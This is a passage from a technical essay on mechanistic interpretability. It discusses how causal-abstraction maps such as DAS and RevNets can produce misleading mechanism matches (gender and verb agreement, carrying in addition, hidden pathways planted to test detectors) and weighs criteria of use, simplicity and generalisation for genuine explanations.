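For the gender rule, Sutter and colleagues trained their maps for Pythia-1B on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. Because a sentence can continue in several grammatical ways, they measured how much a swap raised the odds of the intended verb form instead of measuring IIA. The combined maps had a strong effect at many layers, and plain rotations had a weaker one. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best combined map multiplied the odds by about 17 and the best rotation by about 8. In GPT-2 Medium,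 the best combined map multiplied them by about 12 and the best rotation by about 13, so a rotation was enough to make gender affect the verb. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether this rotation joined two unrelated directions.

The next test was two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where a carry variable is a plausible part of a real algorithm. An earlier benchmark had proposed this variable, but rotations failed to find it. The combined maps, trained on 34,400 pairs, controlled it well on 1,000 test examples, with the best results at layer 20. But the erasure test suggested that addition barely needs the two dimensions the maps use.

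In a second control, Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map to change the answer by a number $n$ other than 10. With $n = 3$, for example, putting "no carry" into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 88. No sensible addition algorithm does this, yet the maps reached an IIA of at least 96.6% for every $n$ from 1 to 9. Success with $n = 10$ is therefore poor evidence that the model carries in this way.

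Another map linked a review's topic to its sentiment. Llama read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and judged them positive or negative. Through the map, an entertainment topic pushed the judgment towards "positive" and a food topic pushed it towards "negative", whatever the adjectives were. On nouns and adjectives that were not in the training data, swapping the topic multiplied the odds of the intended judgment by about 37.

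To check what the maps had found, Sutter and colleagues moved states along the two trained coordinates and recorded the outputs. For gender and carrying, the inputs separated along one diagonal, but the outputs changed along the other. The unmodified states lay in a region where the output stayed the same. For ordinary number agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. The pattern for gender and carrying is a useful warning sign, but it can't rule out that the model stores the proposed variable somewhere else, perhaps non-linearly.

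### Which false links would a ban on unused directions remove?

A ban on reading neurons with no outgoing weights would exclude both the added gender neuron and the disconnected neuron in the copying network. But a strict null-space rule would also reject the correct direction, (0, 0, 1).

Ordinary language models use gender to choose "he" or "she" and number to choose "is" or "are". A test that covers all later outputs would therefore count both the gender and number directions as used and allow a map to join them. If we tested only the choice between "is" and "are", gender would count as unused, and the ban would prevent a map from joining the two.

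But sometimes both directions affect the same word. In French, the past participle of *aller* is *allé* for one man, *allée* for one woman, *allés* for several men and *allées* for several women. Suppose a model chooses the feminine ending from $g$ and the plural ending from $n$. The map $\varphi(g, n) = (g, n - g)$ still mixes the two, so swapping the first coordinate from a sentence about one woman into a sentence about one man produces the feminine plural *allées*, even though the model never uses gender to choose the plural ending. A ban on unused directions doesn't rule out this map, because the word depends on both directions.

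Sutter and colleagues call two such directions causally independent but don't define the term formally. They treat it as a sign of independence if the features are unrelated in the training data, or if moving along one direction leaves the boundary for the other unchanged. Recognising the false link therefore takes some knowledge of the task or of how the directions interact, as well as knowing that later layers use them.

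Two active neurons can also mislead us when they normally cancel. Grant and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe a network that decides by the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4,$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal on every natural input. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives $y = 1$ and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives $y = -1$. Replacing only $h_2$ produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which also gives −1. The swap reproduces the source's decision, although the network's natural decisions depend only on $h_3$ and $h_4$. A test that changes one neuron at a time counts $h_2$ as used. A test that moves $h_1$ and $h_2$ together would show that they cancel. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

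### Measuring unnatural states

In this recombined state, $h_1$ and $h_2$ differ, which never happens on a natural input. We might therefore detect false mechanisms by comparing the states that interventions write with natural ones.

Grant and colleagues compared natural states with the states produced by three intervention methods. The first method adds the average difference between two groups of states. The second replaces a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as combinations of a few features. The third is a version of DAS. Their main measure was the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to turn it into another. For example, the distance between {0, 1} and {0.3, 1.3} is 0.3. All three methods produced states that were further from natural states than two sets of natural states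 were from each other.

An unnatural state can be harmless if later layers ignore what is unnatural about it. It becomes misleading when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a computation that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example with three later neurons:

$$\max(0,\, 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\quad \max(0,\, h_2 - 0.5),\quad \max(0,\, h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

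Suppose a network computes several neurons from a hidden state and answers A if their sum is positive and B otherwise. The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The last of the computed neurons is zero for all four states. Subtracting the mean B state from the mean A state gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to the B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now answers A, but only because the last computed neuron has become active.

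Grant and colleagues' remedy is the penalty that keeps each written state close to an average of natural states with the intended variable values. Across 30 trained maps in their synthetic tasks, distance from natural states explained 73% of the variation in IIA, and larger distances went with lower accuracy. This supports reducing the distance, but an average of natural states may not itself be natural. In the three-neuron network, the average state for A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three neurons are zero, so the network answers B. Grant and colleagues also warn that smaller distances don't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

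Another proposed check measures how the divergence affects the output. It fits a flat surface to the natural states nearest to the written one and finds the part of the written state that lies off this surface. It then adds that part to many natural states. If the output barely changes in every case, the check counts the divergence as harmless.

### Detecting the wrong mechanism

Testing such checks is difficult because nobody knows which successful interventions in an ordinary model are misleading. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway had units of the form

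$$\max(0,\; u \cdot z - b),$$

where $z$ is the input to a later layer's MLP. They set $b$ slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot z$ on any benchmark prompt. The units were therefore zero on those prompts and the models' decisions stayed the same, but an intervention could activate them. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which successes depended on them.

The tasks were subject–verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she". Three kinds of pathway made at least some individual neurons unusually active. A fourth, in-range kind was designed to be harder to detect. It spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each within its natural range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

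After an intervention, the Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC) detector forces every later MLP neuron into the range it has on natural inputs with the same output, then measures how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears. In the three-neuron network, the last neuron is always zero on natural inputs whose output is A. Forcing it back to zero removes the whole preference for A, so the detector would flag that intervention.

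The table shows how well the scores separate successes through a planted pathway from genuine ones. Each number is the probability that a random success through a planted pathway scores higher than a random genuine success, so 0.5 is chance. The distance is from the flat surface fitted to nearby natural states. The scores in the last column are computed after projecting later activity onto similar natural activity, which can reveal unusual combinations.

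| Model and task | Distance, visible pathways | HPC, visible pathways | HPC, in-range | HPC with projection, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 Small, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
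| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Distance often did worse than chance because misleading successes lay closer to natural states than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change alter the decision, while a genuine change of mechanism often requires a larger one. HPC worked well for the visible pathways, but Liu and Chen designed those pathways to produce the kind of activity that HPC measures. The in-range results are a better test, and no method was reliable on all of them.

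DAS often relied mainly on the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the gender task in models with visible pathways, the planted pathways supplied most of the decision in 81% to 100% of its successes. On GPT-2, they added a penalty for unusual later activity. In the matched gender runs, this cut the share of successes that relied mainly on the planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped much less when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but 92% to 100% of its remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways.

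In the original models, which have no planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. The exceptions came from restricted DAS in Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen excluded the most prominent direction of variation and the direction DAS had already found, 49 of 154 successes on agreement showed this dependence. They can't confirm that these are false mechanisms, because there is no planted pathway to switch off.

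The low figure for standard interventions is reassuring only about visible pathways, because the same criterion caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that used visible planted pathways but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range planted pathways. HPC also ignores attention and earlier token positions.

### What these checks do to the triviality construction

In the two-bit network, a distance check would reject the original construction, which writes states far from natural ones, but not the version that stays within 0.015 of natural states. In general, the map can stay this close whenever some input naturally produces the required answer. If an algorithm needs an answer that the network never gives on a natural input, a distance check blocks it unless some natural state is already close to producing that answer.

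The penalty that pulls states towards averages doesn't prevent a false match with the XOR algorithm either, because a map can produce exactly the states that minimise it. The other algorithm copies the whole input into $v$ and answers wrongly when $v$ differs from the input. In that case no natural state has the intended mixture of values, so the penalty has no target.

HPC would give the construction a score of zero, even with the distant states. The two-bit network only compares its second neuron with 0.5, and that neuron is 0 or 1 after every swap, as it is on natural inputs, so the later computation is normal. The inverse map computes the answer before that computation starts, and HPC checks only what happens afterwards. In a deeper network, a map can write a state close enough to a natural one that later activity is almost natural too.

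A trained map may not be able to write this precisely. Researchers could add these penalties to the RevNet experiments on random networks to see how much of the high IIA remains.

The false link between gender and number can pass the same checks. Swapping a woman into the man's sentence writes (1, 1), which is the natural state for a sentence about several women, so neither the state nor the later activity is unusual. The penalty towards averages could still detect this case, because it compares the written state with natural states that have the intended values. The swap was supposed to change only gender, so the intended subject is one woman, whose natural state is (1, −1).

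## If an abstraction passes every intervention test, why require that it reflect used information?

An abstraction can pass every intervention test and still give a false account of how the network reaches its answers when nobody intervenes. This matters to anyone who wants to know what the network's answers depend on or how it will behave on new inputs, though perhaps not to someone who only wants to control the network through the map.

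Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, describe a small circuit that shows the problem. It solves the hierarchical equality task with two internal nodes. The first, $d_1$, holds $L$, which is 1 if the first pair of items matches and 0 if it doesn't. The second, $d_2$, holds the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four items. No node holds $R$, the corresponding value for the second pair. The output copies $d_2$, and no later step uses $d_1$.

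We can still match this circuit to the algorithm that computes $L$ and $R$ and then compares them. Write $[x = y]$ for 1 if $x$ equals $y$ and 0 otherwise, and let

$$\varphi(d_1, d_2) = (d_1,\; [d_1 = d_2]), \qquad \varphi^{-1}(l, r) = (l,\; [l = r]).$$

The answer is 1 exactly when $L$ equals $R$, so comparing the two nodes recovers $R$. If both pairs match, the state and its coordinates are both (1, 1). Replacing $L$ with 0 changes the coordinates to (0, 1), which the inverse map turns into the state (0, 0). The circuit then answers no, as the algorithm does. The two also agree after every other swap.

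### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that the circuit implements the algorithm. On their definition, a system implements an algorithm if some permitted map makes the algorithm a constructive abstraction of the system, and they are willing to permit any invertible map. They start from a theory of causal explanation associated with the philosopher James Woodward. On this theory, we explain an outcome by finding what makes a difference to it and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A contrived map lets us answer every such question that can be stated in the algorithm's terms. The interventions also combine properly, since we can set $L$ and $R$ in either order and setting one doesn't change the other.

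Geiger and colleagues don't think every implementation explains much. If a child solved the task the way the circuit does, we might not want to credit her success to noticing whether the second pair matched. A good explanation should also let us predict what she will do next. If she really compares the two relations, and she has succeeded with shapes and faces, she should also succeed with arrows once she can tell up from down. Researchers see only a small sample of a system's behavior, and they often want to predict what it will do after more training. Geiger and colleagues think a contrived map is enough only for explaining one precisely defined behavior of one system at one time, which is rarely the goal.

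In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues call a feature faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, a definition they take from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. By this definition, matching the algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient. They also argue that a test can't be detecting faithful features if it accepts almost any pairing of an input feature with an output behavior.

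The two sides are closer than this suggests. Neither thinks that a contrived map explains how a network works, and *Causal Abstraction*, the main statement of the theory, warns against "just-so" stories divorced from a model's internal workings. Part of the disagreement is about the word "implements", but the word matters because readers who learn that a model implements an algorithm will usually take this as an explanation of what the model does.

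### Why Chalmers's reply doesn't stop the theorem

Putnam and Searle raised a similar worry about ordinary physical objects. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A while a rock goes through three slightly different physical states. If we label the rock's first and third states A and its second state B, the rock counts as running the program. The labels don't specify what the rock would have done if the program had started in state B, and they treat the whole rock as a single unit.

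The rock therefore fails Chalmers's requirement of parts with matching causal relations. The circuit meets it because $L$ and $R$ each have their own coordinate, and the circuit responds correctly when we change either or both. But the requirement does not specify what may count as a part. The coordinate for $R$ is a relation between two nodes, and the theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* uses the same freedom on a much larger scale.

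Requiring each part to be a separate group of neurons would reject the circuit's map, but it would also reject the rotation that correctly describes the two-neuron network for "p and q". Other philosophers have suggested allowing only "natural" parts, or deciding what the internal states represent before asking what they compute. Any such limit would need the independent justification that Geiger and colleagues ask for.

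### Testing the circuit for use

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding gives a possible justification in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). The paper on computational explanation, which she co-wrote, takes its three criteria for representation from her earlier work. The criteria are information, use and possible misrepresentation, and she offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition.

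The circuit meets the first criterion for $L$. Harding counts the criterion as met when a probe can predict the property well on new data, and here the probe only has to read the first node.

To test the second, Harding would reduce the information the state carries about the property, change nothing else, and check whether performance gets worse. The table shows two ways of doing this for $L$, either by setting the first node to 1 directly or by setting $L$ to 1 through the map.

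| First pair | Second pair | State | Normal answer | First node set to 1 | $L$ set to 1 through the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | (1, 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| match | differ | (1, 0) | no | no | no |
| differ | match | (0, 0) | no | no | yes |
| differ | differ | (0, 1) | yes | yes | no |

Setting the node directly makes no answers wrong, while changing $L$ through the map makes half of them wrong. This is because the map keeps $R$ fixed. $R$ exists in this circuit only as a comparison between the nodes, so keeping it fixed while $L$ changes means rewriting the second node as well, and that rewriting is what changes the answer. The dependence on $L$ therefore comes from the intervention, and it seems wrong to say that the circuit uses $L$.

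A defender of the map could object that this favors nodes over other coordinates, which the "p and q" network shows we can't do in general. This circularity makes a general rule about use hard to state. In this circuit, however, we can remove the first node and every answer will still be right. Someone who relied on the algorithm without working through the map would expect removing it to cause errors.

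*Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, supports this verdict. It argues that putting information into a convenient format may not be enough for representation if no other part of the system receives that information, because it then plays no role in behavior or its explanation.

The third criterion is meant to help explain failures. In one of Harding's examples, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. Now suppose both pairs match in the circuit's input, but a fault sets the first node to 0. The circuit still outputs yes, but under the map $L$ and $R$ are both 0, as if the circuit had evaluated both pairs incorrectly and the two errors had cancelled. If the fault sets the second node to 0 instead, the output is wrong,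 and the map attributes the error to the second pair, which the circuit never evaluated separately. The map allows for misrepresentation but explains these failures poorly.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires use but drops the third criterion, misrepresentation, as redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops misrepresentation, and objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task, which makes claims about representation less general. The contrived map would still fail without the third criterion, because it doesn't meet the second, use. But defining use relative to a task can help, as it did with gender and verb number.

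We don't know how the later layers of a trained network read a property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. An erasure counts only if it makes the predictions of every plausible, successful probe less certain. She provisionally suggests that a plausible probe should be linear, and that no smaller probe of the same kind should do at least as well.

This makes the test practical, but it can miss a variable that no linear probe can find or that the network stores in several copies. The best evidence for the rule comes from cases such as two-digit addition, where erasure cast doubt on a carry variable that had passed the swap test.

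### Would a simple map be enough?

Harding's limits on probes show that testing whether information is used already relies on some idea of simplicity. We could instead drop the test and require only that the map be simple.

If we allow only linear maps, the circuit no longer matches the algorithm. With a linear map, the change a swap makes depends only on the difference between the source and the base. Suppose we replace $L$ in the base (1, 1) with its value from the source (0, 1), and in the base (1, 0) with its value from the source (0, 0). The difference is (−1, 0) both times, so both swaps must make the same change. But the first has to turn a yes into a no, and the second a no into a yes.

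Limiting the map's size would not help, because a map that compares two bits is about as small as a non-linear map can be. The verdict therefore depends on how we measure simplicity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. They mention that Aryaman Arora and colleagues have adapted Hewitt and Liang's random-label check from probing to causal abstraction. This check measures how well a method can fit random labels, but it doesn't provide a threshold for how much is too much.

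Requiring linear maps would also exclude real non-linear variables, such as the "onion" representations in small recurrent networks. And it can be hard to tell whether a variable is really non-linear. Geiger and colleagues cite a study that found a non-linear representation of the board in a model trained on Othello games, but also later work that casts doubt on that finding. If whether a representation looks linear depends on which variable we look for, a failed search for a linear representation may only mean that we chose the wrong variable.

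The main evidence for preferring simple maps is that simpler maps became sufficient as the 410M Pythia model learned its task. Geiger and colleagues add that both people and neural networks seem to learn in ways that favor short descriptions. Some networks also begin to generalise at about the same time as algorithmic structure replaces memorised answers. Both points are reasons to look for simple algorithms, but the map to a simple algorithm can still be enormously complicated.

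### Does the abstraction hold for new inputs?

Geiger and colleagues put more weight on generalisation. Suppose a network receives two bits, copies the first to its output and ignores the second. If the two bits are equal on every input we test, an algorithm that copies the second bit will pass. The outputs will still agree if we set the copied value to 0 or 1 in both the network and the algorithm. But the second bit doesn't cause the network's output, so on the input (1, 0) the algorithm predicts 0 while the network outputs 1.

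When the bits are equal, the algorithm gives the right outputs but is a false account of what causes them. Changing one input bit at a time would expose the mistake, so a test of use and a test on new inputs both work here. Neither test can cover every case, because for any set of tested inputs, some other network behaves identically on them and differently elsewhere.

There is some evidence that good abstractions help with prediction. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when a language model's answers would be correct. In one of their five tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. They used DAS to locate the relevant variables on familiar prompts, then changed details that shouldn't matter, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign.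 These changes made the models less accurate.

Their strongest method takes a variable's value from the new prompt and inserts it into runs on familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. If the model then tends to repeat its answer to the new prompt, the method predicts that this answer is correct. They reason that the model has probably fitted the new prompt into its usual procedure.

Huang and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. On the changed prompts, their strongest method improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. On familiar prompts, methods based on causal variables roughly matched or slightly outperformed the model's own confidence.

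The earlier methods included probes trained on activations chosen without regard to their causal role. The result is therefore evidence for preferring variables with a demonstrated effect over information that is merely readable, and it gives some support to requiring that an abstraction reflect used information. But the maps were all linear, and the researchers used algorithms that earlier work had already checked, so the study doesn't show whether contrived maps would have predicted any worse. Repeating it with RevNets would test this directly. The closest evidence is the experiment with unseen names, in which a RevNet kept working for a trained Pythia model but failed for a random one.

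Generalisation tests don't rule out every contrived map. The map for the circuit compares two nodes in the same way whatever the items are, so it works on any new input that the circuit handles correctly.

The standard can also reject descriptions that are right within limits. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute "(A and B) or C" from three conditions. At one location that seemed to hold the final answer, IIA was only about 0.78. They grouped the inputs by which ones could be swapped successfully. In the group where the match worked, "A and B" was mostly false, so the answer usually equalled C. The location could therefore appear to hold the whole answer while tracking only C. Discarding the match because it didn't generalise would have meant losing the clue that Li and colleagues used to find the missing variable, "A and B". They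 also trained classifiers that could tell which group a new input belonged to.

A false match can pass all three standards. The linear map that makes gender control verb number is simple, works on new sentences, and may join two directions that the model uses for other purposes. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes using linguistic theory to limit the permitted maps in advance, with constraints that experiments could prove wrong. English verbs don't agree with their subjects in gender, so such a constraint could rule out this map before anyone trained it. But linguistic theory describes the language, and a model may have learned another way to produce the same sentences.
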